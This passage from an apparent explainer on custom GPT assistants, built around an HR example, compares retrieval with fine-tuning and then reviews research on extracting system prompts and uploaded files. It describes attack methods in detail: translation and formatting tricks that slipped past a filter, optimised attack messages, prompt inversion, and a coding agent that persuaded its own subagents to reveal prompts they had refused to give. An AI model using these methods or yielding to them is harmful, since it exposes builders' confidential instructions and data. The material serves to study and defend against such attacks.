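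The model decides from the user's message whether to search the uploaded files. The search tool also rewrites queries. In OpenAI's example, "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" becomes "primary office building height". A poor rewrite can drop an important word, such as the "not" in a question about who does not qualify for a benefit.

This is why OpenAI's guide for builders advises using knowledge files for reference material and putting rules in the instructions. If HR writes its rule about the Leeds office into a long file, the rule reaches the model only when a question resembles the chunk containing it, and a question about relocation allowances might not.

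### How much of a file the model reads

Take a manual of 100,000 tokens and the default settings from the Assistants API guide, which OpenAI last revised after November 2025. The first chunk covers 800 tokens and every further chunk adds 400 new ones, so the number of chunks is

$$1 + \frac{100{,}000 - 800}{400} = 249$$

For the GPT-4 and o-series models, the tool returned at most 20 chunks, within a budget of 16,000 tokens. Twenty 800-token chunks fill that budget, so the model read at most 16% of the manual. It read less if the chunks overlapped, since twenty consecutive chunks cover only $800 + 19 \times 400 = 8{,}400$ tokens, or about 8%.

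This arithmetic still applies despite the closing of the Assistants API, because the newer *Retrieval* guide keeps the same chunk size and overlap. A search returns 10 results by default and 50 at most, which cover no more than 8% and 40% of the same manual, respectively.

The second example concerns the direct route in ChatGPT Enterprise, where uploaded documents can fill up to 110,000 tokens of the context window. Documents that fit within this limit together go in whole. A single document that is too long goes in from the beginning until it reaches the limit. For several documents that are too long together, ChatGPT first divides 55,000 tokens equally among them. It then divides the other 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each. If there are $m$ documents and document $i$ has $r_i$ tokens left after the equal division, its share is

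$$t_i = \frac{55{,}000}{m} + 55{,}000 \times \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

This holds as long as every document is longer than its equal share. For files of 20,000, 60,000 and 200,000 tokens, it gives:

| File length | Equal share | Left over | Second share | Total in context | Part of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,333 | 1,667 | 407 | about 18,700 | 94% |
| 60,000 | 18,333 | 41,667 | 10,185 | about 28,500 | 48% |
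| 200,000 | 18,333 | 181,667 | 44,407 | about 62,700 | 31% |

The two shorter files total 80,000 tokens, so without the longest file the model would read both in full. Adding a large manual just in case means the model reads less than half of the middle file directly. The rest is still in the search index, but the model has to search for it. OpenAI says that fewer, more focused documents generally give more accurate answers, and this way of dividing the space among files is one reason.

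These numbers may be out of date. The help page has no fixed date, still gives advice for o-series models, and warns that the details can change without notice. It also says that the amount of text placed directly in the context varies by type of use, so the amount may differ between a GPT's knowledge files and files a user attaches to a chat.

### Questions that fail

Search works well when the answer is in one place and the question resembles that passage, as with "How many days of leave can I carry over?" One relevant chunk is enough to answer this, even though the model hasn't received the other 84% of the manual.

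No chunk is especially similar to a request like "Summarise the manual", so the search returns a more or less arbitrary selection of chunks, and the model writes a fluent summary of that selection. The Assistants API guide lists better support for summaries as future work, because the tool was built for search queries. For very long documents, OpenAI advises summarising each piece and then asking for a summary of the summaries.

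Questions about absence are more treacherous, since the failure looks like an answer. An employee asks whether any policy covers leave for fertility treatment. With a minimum score of zero, the search returns its closest matches whether or not a relevant passage exists, and if none of them mentions fertility treatment, the model is likely to say that there is no such policy. Suppose the chance that HR has one is 80% and the search finds an existing passage nine times in ten. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the policy exists is still

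$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2} \approx 29\%$$

OpenAI's sample instructions tell the assistant to reply "No information found" if it can't find the answer. That wording is better than simply answering "no", provided the user understands that the assistant searched the documents without reading them all.

Lists and comparisons can fail because they need many passages at once. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each passage, and eight policies require a director's signature, it finds all eight only $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time, assuming that the misses are independent. Otherwise, the user typically sees a list of six or seven that looks complete. According to OpenAI's Enterprise page, GPT-series models ran one search per prompt, while o-series models could run two or three, adapting each to the previous results. The page's example for the o-series is a question that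 covers early retirement, parental leave and overseas transfer. Prompts that needed more than three searches could still go wrong, so OpenAI suggests asking one question at a time.

A search can also return the wrong passage with no sign of an error. If HR leaves last year's leave policy in the files next to this year's, the two are so similar in meaning that the search may not rank the new one first. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, says that retrieval moves the reliability problem from the model to the search, because a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it.

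A model may still answer incorrectly when the right passage is supplied alongside others. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 1,000 harmless questions from an existing test. The models answered between 4% and 10% correctly without documents, and between 82% and 92% when given the documents that held the answer. When distracting documents were mixed in and the number of useful ones was capped, accuracy fell to between 20% and 33%. Part of that drop may come from the cap, and larger commercial models would probably do better, but adding distracting documents clearly lowers accuracy.

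### Reading a file and training on it

Training would use the file in another way. In fine-tuning, a developer runs the model over the text and adjusts the weights so that the text becomes more likely. For a file with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, the usual procedure starts from the existing weights $\theta$ and looks for new weights $\theta'$ that reduce

$$L(\theta') = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta'}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

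Afterwards the developer can throw the file away. If $D(u)$ stands for the passages that the search finds for the question $u$, an assistant with uploaded files draws its answer $y$ from $P_\theta(y \mid s, D(u), u)$, and a fine-tuned model draws it from $P_{\theta'}(y \mid s, u)$. In practice this affects almost everything a builder might care about:

| | Uploaded file | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
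| What changes | The text in the context window | The model's weights |
| After the chat ends | The file stays in storage, and the next chat has to fetch its text again | The effect stays in the weights for every chat |
| Correcting a fact | Replace the file | Train again and test whether the old answer has gone |
| Deleting | Delete the file and its index entries | Return to the weights from before the training |
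| Naming a source | The assistant can point to a file and passage | The model has no record of where it learned something |
| Who might extract the content | Anyone who can question the assistant, sometimes including the original file | Anyone who can question the tuned model, as far as it has memorised the text |

Suppose HR raises the carry-over limit from five days to eight. If the policy is an uploaded file, HR replaces that file, and new chats get the new rule. However, OpenAI notes that search results can include a removed file for a short time, and a chat that was already open probably still has the old paragraph in its context. If the model was fine-tuned on the policy, HR would have to train it again and then check that it no longer answers "five", however the question is phrased.

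A custom GPT doesn't cite its sources automatically. Builders who want citations should ask for them in the instructions and specify a format. In the Assistants API, the tool attached the source file's name to the answer, which is more reliable than a reference the model writes itself.

The last row of the table matters for security. A company can keep the disciplinary guide out of the staff's assistant by leaving out the file, and give managers a separate assistant that has it. Once a guide is in a model's weights, no setting can hide it from some users and show it to others. But uploaded files exist as complete documents that someone might steal or tamper with.

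### What the head-to-head experiments found

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on events that happened after the training of its three models had ended. It used 910 multiple-choice questions, written with GPT-4, about events in the United States between August and November 2023. Each model received the relevant Wikipedia text either through a search or through fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with over 10,000 questions about events of 2024 that each required combining several facts. Questions in both tests had four options, so guessing gives 25%.

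| Model and test | No added text | Retrieval | Trained on the text | Trained with ten paraphrases | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 2023 events | 48% | 88% | 50% | 59% | – |
| Llama 2 7B, 2023 events | 35% | 59% | 22% | 39% | – |
| Mistral 7B, 2024 events | 28% | 65% | 32% | – | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B, 2024 events | 28% | 67% | 33% | – | 83% |

The first two rows come from Ovadia and colleagues and the others from Yang and colleagues. Training on the plain text, which is what people imagine when they talk about training an assistant on a file, barely helped, and it made Llama 2 worse on the 2023 events. Accuracy rose with each additional paraphrase, but even with ten versions of every passage it stayed well below that of retrieval. Adding retrieval to the fine-tuned models gave lower scores than retrieval alone.

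These tests somewhat overstate how well retrieval works. The questions were written from the same short passages that the search had to find, so each matched a specific passage more neatly than employees' questions often do. Yang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA that needs less computing power, and full training might have done better. *RING* (2026) compares the two kinds of training on news from 2025, using newer models. Without any search, Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the English questions correctly after LoRA and 27% after full training, while the larger Qwen3-14B answered 23% and 29%. Full training helps a little, but accuracy is still too low for uses such as an HR assistant.

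The last column of the table shows the strongest evidence for training. Models that Yang and colleagues trained on questions and answers beat retrieval by about 16 percentage points. But the training and test questions came from the same passages, and many must have been near-duplicates, even though DeepSeek's model wrote one set and GPT-4 the other. The models may also have learned what a correct option looks like in machine-written questions. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of training mixes knowledge with pattern learning. To do the same, HR would have to write thousands of questions with correct answers and repeat the work whenever a policy changed.

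Fine-tuning on new facts can also damage what the model knew before. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the proportion of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than ones that agreed with its existing knowledge, and its tendency to make things up rose linearly with the number of new facts it learned. This may happen because, according to work reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a model that has learned a new fact becomes more likely to produce the words of that answer even where they are irrelevant.

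What a model can do with a fact also depends on whether the fact is in its context window or was learned in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as the director of a film that doesn't exist. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave the name first, then asked for the name given the description. Accuracy was near zero, because the model chose other names it had seen in that position during training. When they placed the same sentences in the context window, accuracy was nearly perfect. An assistant must make this kind of reversal to answer "Who approves overseas transfers?" from a policy that reads "The finance director approves overseas transfers."

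Reading's advantage over training shrank in harder settings. With 2,200 short articles about an invented system of categories, reading did only moderately better, and neither method did well on categories about which the articles gave a single fact. Lampinen and colleagues also had to cut their largest datasets to an eighth for the reading condition, because long contexts interfered with the model's answers. Fine-tuning matched reading, and sometimes beat it, when they added model-written rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the texts to the training data. This option is open to a company with engineers but not to a builder who can only upload files. The reading condition had no search step, so the near-perfect score applies to text already in the context window.

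Retrieval does worse than training when the difficulty of a question lies in the reasoning. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested a small general model, Gemma 3 4B, and its medically trained version, MedGemma 4B, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The general model got 46.4% right, and 47.3% with retrieval from a collection of medical explanations, a difference that could be chance. The medical model got 53.3% without retrieval and 51.4% with it. These questions ask for a diagnosis from a set of findings, and looking up a passage does little to help with that. MedGemma had also learned from far more medical text than any builder would upload. A pilot in an appendix to *CRMA* (2026) found a similar result for personal notes. On questions that required inference, a tiny fine-tuned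 model did better than retrieval with Gemini 2.0 Flash, winning all ten in its best collection. The pilot is so small that it is at most a reason to run a proper test.

None of this gives HR a reason to prefer training to uploading files. Its assistant has to look up rules that change and cite their sources, and retrieval is more accurate and easier to correct for that task. The experiments used mostly small models, so the exact percentages won't carry over to the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, but the practical differences in the table comparing the two methods don't depend on model size.

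### When a file contradicts the model's training

A model with a file in its context window still tends towards what it learned in training. When the two conflict, its answer may follow either one. *FineTuneBench* (2024) notes that models do not reliably keep to the text they receive, especially when it contradicts their training.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* that models frequently added knowledge from their training even when told to answer only from the documents provided. This is hard to notice when an HR policy follows common practice, because the model's guess matches the file. The risk is greater with rules that differ slightly from what most companies do. If the company's leave year starts in October, an answer that assumes January will sound reasonable to a new employee, who has no reason to check it.

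HR can test for this by listing the company's ten or so unusual policies and asking about each in several ways. It can also require the assistant to quote the exact sentence from the file next to every answer, as OpenAI's sample instructions do. The quotation doesn't guarantee that the model based its answer on that sentence, but the reader can compare it with the document and spot a mismatch.

HR shouldn't want the model to accept everything in an uploaded file, because it would then accept a typing error that gives everyone 200 days of leave, or a false figure that someone inserted on purpose.

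### Harmless files and unsafe answers

Files can also weaken a model's refusals. An and colleagues sent 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant. Another model judged the answers. Adding documents markedly changed the behaviour of eight of the eleven models, mostly by making them give more unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

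The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied the dangerous information, but only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained anything harmful. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in 7.9% of cases with harmless paragraphs and 31.5% with harmful ones, so the total breaks down as

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% = 9.2\%$$

About four fifths of the unsafe answers followed harmless documents. Such documents raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 11.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 0.3% to 0.7%. In some cases the model put the information to the opposite use, turning a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit. In others it added dangerous knowledge that it would have withheld without the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely covers summarising sources, so the model treats the request as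 an ordinary reading task.

To separate the possible causes more carefully, Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents with the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, the rate of unsafe answers stayed about the same or fell for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly for Phi, and rose clearly for Qwen. Random documents made every model safer, so the length of the context can't be the sole cause. Some of that safety may only mean that a model found no answer in a random document, such as an article about arboretums, and not that it was unwilling to give one.

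The two studies used different models and different ways of deciding that a document was harmless. Together, they support the claim that documents containing dangerous information weaken refusals, and they suggest that the effect of truly harmless documents depends on the model. An ordinary document such as an HR leave policy is a minor concern in this respect. A builder who uploads a chemistry handbook or a guide to computer security should test the finished assistant with harmful questions, since the model's safety scores without files are a poor guide to how it will respond with them.

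### Conversations and later training

One real connection between these assistants and training is that the platform may use people's conversations to improve its future models. This is probably part of the reason for the common belief. For custom GPTs, it depends on the plan. OpenAI doesn't use data from Business, Enterprise and Edu plans for training by default. It may use data from the consumer plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) unless the user has opted out in the data controls.

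This kind of training happens later, on many people's conversations, and changes a general model that everyone uses. It doesn't teach HR's assistant anything about leave. If an employee corrects the assistant on Monday, the next conversation starts without that correction, whatever her settings. Only a change to the instructions or files will make the correction last.

The setting matters for confidentiality, but the builder may not control it, because OpenAI's rule depends on the plan of the person using the GPT. If a consultant builds a GPT on a company plan and shares it publicly, someone on a free account can ask about the consultant's files, and OpenAI may use that conversation, including the answers, for training. A future model would probably retain little from a few such passages, since models learn isolated facts slowly. The more immediate risk for a document that must not leave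 the company is that an outsider can read parts of it in the GPT's answers.

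## Laboratory experiments on extracting system prompts

An assistant's answers can leak the builder's instructions just as they can leak the text of an uploaded file. For example, HR wants its assistant to quote, summarise and translate the leave policy. The assistant can use the same abilities to reveal HR's instructions, which are in the same sequence of tokens as the policy.

Copying is also easy once it has begun. Let $s_1$ to $s_n$ be the tokens of the system prompt $s$, and let $a$ be the attacker's message. The chance that the model answers by copying out the whole prompt is

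$$P(s \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s, a, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Most of the uncertainty is in the first few tokens, where the model may refuse instead of writing HR's first words. After HR's first line, the most likely continuation is HR's second line. If the model then copies each token correctly with a probability of 0.9999, it reproduces all 700 tokens $0.9999^{700} \approx 93\%$ of the time, so an attacker who wants the exact text mainly has to get the model to start copying it.

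Researchers have tested four ways of extracting system prompts: asking the assistant for the prompt, using an algorithm to search for a message that makes the assistant reveal it, inferring it from the assistant's ordinary answers, and letting an AI agent choose the method.

### What counts as a stolen prompt

The strictest measure is an exact match. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. A single changed capital letter makes a guess fail, so they added a looser measure based on ROUGE-L, a standard score for overlap in words. It takes the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in the prompt $s$ and the guess $g$, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the prompt:

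$$R(s, g) = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(s, g)|}{|s|}$$

A guess passes if $R$ is at least 0.9.

Other researchers measure similarity of meaning by turning the original prompt and the extracted text into embeddings and computing their cosine similarity, as a file search does. Two texts about the same subject can score well above zero without sharing any rules, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the prompt leaked.

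Suppose HR's page contains the sentence "Do not tell staff that the Leeds office will close in March", and two attackers each recover a version of it:

| Recovered text | Exact match | Overlap in words | Gives away the closure and its month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not tell staff that the Leeds office will close in May | Fails | 11 of 12 words (92%), passes | Wrong month |
| Staff mustn't learn about the March closure of Leeds | Fails | 3 of 12 words (25%), fails | Yes |

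The second text harms HR more, although it fails both measures of wording. Both texts would probably score high on similarity of meaning, a measure that might not detect the wrong month.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a similar example, with computed scores, in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. The original prompt is an instruction to open the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version with an instruction to refuse these tasks scores 84% on ROUGE-L, while a faithful paraphrase in a different format scores 27%. They therefore also count how many of the original's key terms, such as tool names and constraints, appear in the extracted version. This measure ignores filler, but it can still miss a dropped "not".

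The last measure is how useful the stolen text is to an attacker, meaning how much more often a later attack works when the attacker has the text. This comes closest to what a builder fears, but the result also depends on which later attack the researchers choose.

### Asking for the text, openly or in disguise

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito assume an attacker with no special access, who can send about a hundred messages, each in a new conversation, and sees only the answers. The researchers wrote five requests by hand. These ask directly for the earlier text, tell the model to ignore its instructions, or give the first words of an answer for the model to continue. GPT-4 then paraphrased them into a hundred more. A small model compared the answers and picked the one most likely to be the real prompt. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

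The test set had 853 short texts that stood in for secret prompts: 500 machine-written instructions, 200 opening messages from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and 153 role descriptions from a public collection. Averaged over the three sources, the attack recovered at least 90% of the tokens for 86% of the prompts on GPT-4 and 88% on GPT-3.5. On the other nine models, this share ranged from 68% to 95%. Exact matches were rarer, at 63% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-3.5. The special tokens marking the system prompt in both models did little to protect it.

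More capable models leaked their prompts slightly more often. The correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and the share of prompts extracted was 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with only eleven models.

None of these prompts forbade disclosure, but Microsoft's Bing Chat had an instruction to keep its rules secret. A plain request in English failed, probably because a filter removed answers that contained the prompt. Asking for a Japanese translation worked, and the attackers translated the answer back into English. Asking the model to put a symbol between the words also hides the text from a filter that looks for the original wording. Larger models follow such formatting requests better, which makes them easier to attack this way.

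*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which attacking over several rounds raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%.

### Messages written by an algorithm

*PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the handwritten request with a computer search. The attacker can't see inside the target, but she can download an open model and collect typical system prompts to practise on. Because she knows these prompts, she can calculate how close any message comes to making the open model reveal them.

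Let $D$ be the set of practice prompts, usually 16 of them, and let $\phi$ be the weights of the practice model. The algorithm looks for the message $a$ that minimises

$$L(a) = -\sum_{s \in D} \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \log P_\phi(s_i \mid s, a, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The inner sum is the logarithm of the copying probability at the start of this section, and dividing by $|s|$ keeps long prompts from dominating. A message with a low $L$ makes the practice model output many different prompts, and the attacker hopes the message will also work on an unknown prompt and another model.

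The search starts from 8 to 16 random tokens. For each position, it uses the slope of $L$ to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them and keeps the best. At first it optimises for only the opening 30 or 50 tokens of each practice prompt, and then it lengthens this portion step by step. The search takes about two hours on one graphics card for a model with seven billion weights. The attacker sends several of the finished messages to the target and keeps the longest text that two answers have in common.

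Hui and colleagues tested this on five open models with prompts from five collections, and recovered an average of 82% of the prompts exactly. They then attacked 50 assistants on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots, choosing ones with public prompts so that they could check the results. They recovered 68% of these prompts exactly, compared with 20% using Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's handwritten requests.

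Much of that lead on Poe may come from a prefix that the messages made the model put in front of each sentence to get past any filter. Hui and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of answers containing the whole prompt by about 50 percentage points, to 72%. Without it, the share would have been around 22%, close to the 24% for the handwritten requests, which didn't use a prefix. The tests on open models didn't use one either, so the advantage there came from the search.

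### Working backwards from ordinary answers

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) describes a method called output2prompt. The attacker asks only questions that any user might ask, or collects answers that other people have published, and a separate model infers the prompt from those answers. The method uses neither requests for the prompt nor odd strings of tokens, both of which a platform could in principle learn to recognise.

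The answers contain evidence because different instructions make different answers likely. Let $y_1$ to $y_m$ be answers to the questions $u_1$ to $u_m$. For two candidate prompts $s$ and $s'$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(s \mid y_1, \dots, y_m)}{P(s' \mid y_1, \dots, y_m)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \prod_{j=1}^{m} \frac{P(y_j \mid s, u_j)}{P(y_j \mid s', u_j)}$$

If HR's rule about Leeds doesn't affect answers about annual leave, every factor in the product is 1 when $s$ has the rule and $s'$ lacks it, so no number of such answers will reveal the rule. The attacker needs to ask a question that the rule affects, such as one about the Leeds office.

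Nobody could calculate this for every possible prompt, so Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained a small model to guess the prompt directly. They took the names and descriptions of 26,000 real GPTs and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt for each. They gave GPT-3.5 each prompt and made four harmless requests, such as asking for sample questions or typical uses, to collect 64 short outputs per prompt. They trained the small model to reconstruct the prompt from these outputs. It processes each output separately, so this step needs about a 64th of the memory that processing them together would. Training took four hours on one graphics card.

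In a test on short instructions to Llama 2, the reconstructions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.967 to the originals, but only 21% matched exactly. Reconstructions this close are good enough for copying what an assistant does. Exact names and dates are harder to recover, because a wrong one barely changes the similarity score.

The version for system prompts handles texts of up to 256 tokens, about a third of HR's page. Most current commercial system prompts are probably longer than that too.

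### Agents that choose their own approach

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to what happens. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, gave a coding agent a list of 28 techniques for obtaining a system prompt. Half take one message, such as a claim of authority or a request for a different format. The others take several, such as a small harmless request followed by larger ones. The agent writes the messages itself and chooses the next technique $k$ by the highest value of

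$$\bar{r}_k + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_k}}$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is the technique's success rate so far, $n_k$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of attempts. Suppose that after ten attempts one technique has worked in three of six tries and another has failed in its only try. Their values are $0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38$ and $0 + 2.15 = 2.15$, so the agent gives the second technique another chance. The second term shrinks as the agent learns more about a technique.

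In one case study, Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt, and it answered immediately. Claude Code hands parts of its work to subagents, which have their own system prompts and at first refused to reveal them. When told to use the extraction techniques, Claude Code persuaded the subagents to reveal their prompts. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens.

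Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 commercial models they attacked through developer interfaces, with at most 20 attempts per model. They counted an attack on a model as successful if its answers to different attempts had an average similarity of at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.85, the success rate falls to 46%. They graded only 2% of the results as verbatim, and 68% as containing no more than a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

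Li and colleagues studied longer prompts, and agents that show the user only a final answer or an action on the screen. Their attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of the parts that such prompts usually have. It works on one part at a time, compares each reply with the template and writes the next message to fill the gaps. It also tracks how many new words each reply adds, and stops or starts over when the replies no longer help.

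ExtraHerO was tested on six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers, all running on GPT-4o, with the attack text placed on web pages the agents visited. It recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms in the agents' prompts, while a direct request recovered none. The agent with the 4% result had such long tool descriptions that a short summary of its prompt missed nearly all the key terms, though the summary scored 0.78 for similarity in meaning to the prompt.

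### How the four approaches compare in 2026

The results from 2023 and 2024 are for models that are now mostly out of use. Zheng and colleagues reran the older methods on newer models, making three attempts per method to extract one known prompt of 1,168 tokens. They took the handwritten requests from Raccoon, a published collection. The table shows how close in meaning each method's best attempt came to the known prompt.

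| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests (Raccoon) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Optimised messages (PLeak) | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Reconstruction (output2prompt) | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Agent (Just Ask) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Handwritten requests did best on the first two models and about as well as the agent on the others. A gap of 0.03 is not meaningful with a single prompt and so few attempts. The agent gains more from extra attempts. On Claude Sonnet 4, it went from 0.76 after three attempts to 0.89 after ten, while an agent that made plain requests without the list of techniques stayed at 0.80.

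Li and colleagues' comparison covers 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens, all on GPT-4o. The last column shows how often a later prompt injection using the recovered text succeeded.

| Method | Similarity of meaning | Key terms recovered | Later attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovered text | – | – | 13% |
| Direct request | 0.50 | 17% | 54% |
| Supplying a first line to continue | 0.61 | 20% | 67% |
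| Reconstruction (output2prompt) | 0.41 | 0.3% | 41% |
| Agent (ExtraHerO) | 0.75 | 31% | 77% |

The averages don't show that the two methods differed in reliability. The standard deviation of similarity was 0.34 for the direct request and 0.10 for ExtraHerO. The direct request probably either got most of the prompt or was refused, while ExtraHerO usually got the gist. In both comparisons, the researchers had built the method that performed well, and they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals.

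The last column probably overstates the value of a stolen prompt. Reconstructions with almost none of the key terms still tripled the success of the later attack. One reason may be that the attack with recovered text was also worded differently from the attack without it. Li and colleagues would have needed to test the new wording with irrelevant text to separate the two effects.

Stolen prompts can still be useful to attackers in practice. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a disclosed flaw in the coding assistant Windsurf. An attacker could use information from the prompt to misuse a tool for reading web pages and send out files containing sensitive settings.

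The best evidence for models newer than GPT-4o comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tested extraction on known prompts without protective wording. The similarity between the recovered and the real prompt was 0.79 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 0.78 for GPT-5.2, 0.70 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker in early 2026 could therefore usually learn roughly what a prompt was about and some of its rules, but seldom its exact wording. For HR, this partial information could be enough to reveal the closure.

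### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

An attacker normally has no original system prompt to compare the extracted text with. A model asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones.

The usual way to check an extracted prompt is to see whether repeated attempts agree. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to judge whether a guess was correct based on the answers from other attempts. When its confidence was at least 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time, except on the weakest model, Alpaca 7B, where it was right about 80% of the time. Every service in those experiments had a secret prompt, so the results don't show how well the method works when there is none.

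Without that guarantee, the value of agreement depends on how often inventions agree as well. Let $p$ be the chance, before the test, that a recovered text is real. If real texts agree across attempts with probability $\alpha$ and invented ones with probability $\beta$, then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, agreement raises the chance to 90% if $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 53% if $\beta = 0.8$. A high $\beta$ is realistic because every attempt uses the same weights. A model that learned in training to describe itself as helpful, harmless and honest will do so each time, with or without a system prompt.

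That weakens the result for the 41 models. Companies that offer a model through a developer interface generally leave the system prompt to the customer, so some of the 41 may have had no system prompt to reveal. Eleven named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those kept naming a wrong one in repeated attempts. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained outputs from other companies' models. The six models' answers were consistent but false, on a point anyone can check. The paper's worked example has the same weakness. It counts two answers as a successful extraction because their similarity is 0.89, but the quoted parts would fit almost any assistant.

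Zheng and colleagues defend the test by citing a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and accuracy, but they measured it with known prompts. Their comparisons with outside sources are stronger evidence. xAI has published Grok's system prompt, and the extracted version had a similarity of 0.89 to it. For one of Claude Code's subagents, the similarity to text that others had recovered from the program's files was 0.94. For two open-source command-line tools, the similarity was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

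Even an official text may not show whether an extraction is accurate. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt in several languages and compared it with a version Anthropic had published about nine days earlier. The extractions agreed with one another, but all lacked the same three sentences and had an extra one. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime. The model may also have skipped the same sentences each time, which agreement between languages can't rule out.

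An attacker can also run the recovered prompt on a model of her own and compare its answers with the target's. This comparison tests only the rules her questions trigger. If she asks about leave, a version without the Leeds rule behaves exactly like the original. A builder testing her own assistant doesn't have this problem, because she can check each result against the real text.

### From test prompts to assistants in use

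The prompts in these experiments aren't a fair sample of what builders write. Those on Poe averaged 97 tokens, compared with about 700 for HR's page, and in Li and colleagues' tests a simple attack became less accurate as prompts grew longer and more complex. Several test sets come from public collections, which the models may have seen in training and so can recite more easily. Li and colleagues took many of their longest prompts from collections of leaked ones, which leave out prompts that nobody managed to extract.

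Most experiments also simulate the assistant by giving a model a prompt through a developer interface, without the platform's own instructions, filters or checks for suspicious accounts. In a custom GPT, knowledge files and tool results may also take up much of the context window. These differences can make extraction harder or easier. A platform might block an account that sends a hundred suspicious requests, while a web page or tool result gives an attacker another way to send the model instructions.

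HR can't tell from a rate per prompt how many of its 400 employees would try to extract the text, or what they would do with it. A failed attack also doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito call their results a lower bound, since a determined attacker could send many more messages and adapt each one to the last answer. An employee who has heard a rumour about Leeds has a further advantage over the researchers' attackers, because she can ask about that one point and doesn't need the whole page.

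## Laboratory experiments on stealing from and tampering with uploaded files

To steal one of HR's longer files, a thief usually has to make the search retrieve it piece by piece before the model can repeat it, which isn't necessary for stealing the instructions. Tampering also depends on the search, because a false passage has no effect until someone's question retrieves it.

Researchers measure these attacks on document stores they build themselves, so they know what each store contains and can check what comes out. They call answering from searched documents retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an abbreviation that appears in the titles of many of their papers.

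### Finding a passage and getting the model to repeat it

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, wrote attack messages in two parts. The first part gives the search something to match, such as the name of a disease. The second is a request for the model to repeat the text it has received. The attack fails if the search finds nothing worth repeating, or if the model writes an ordinary answer instead.

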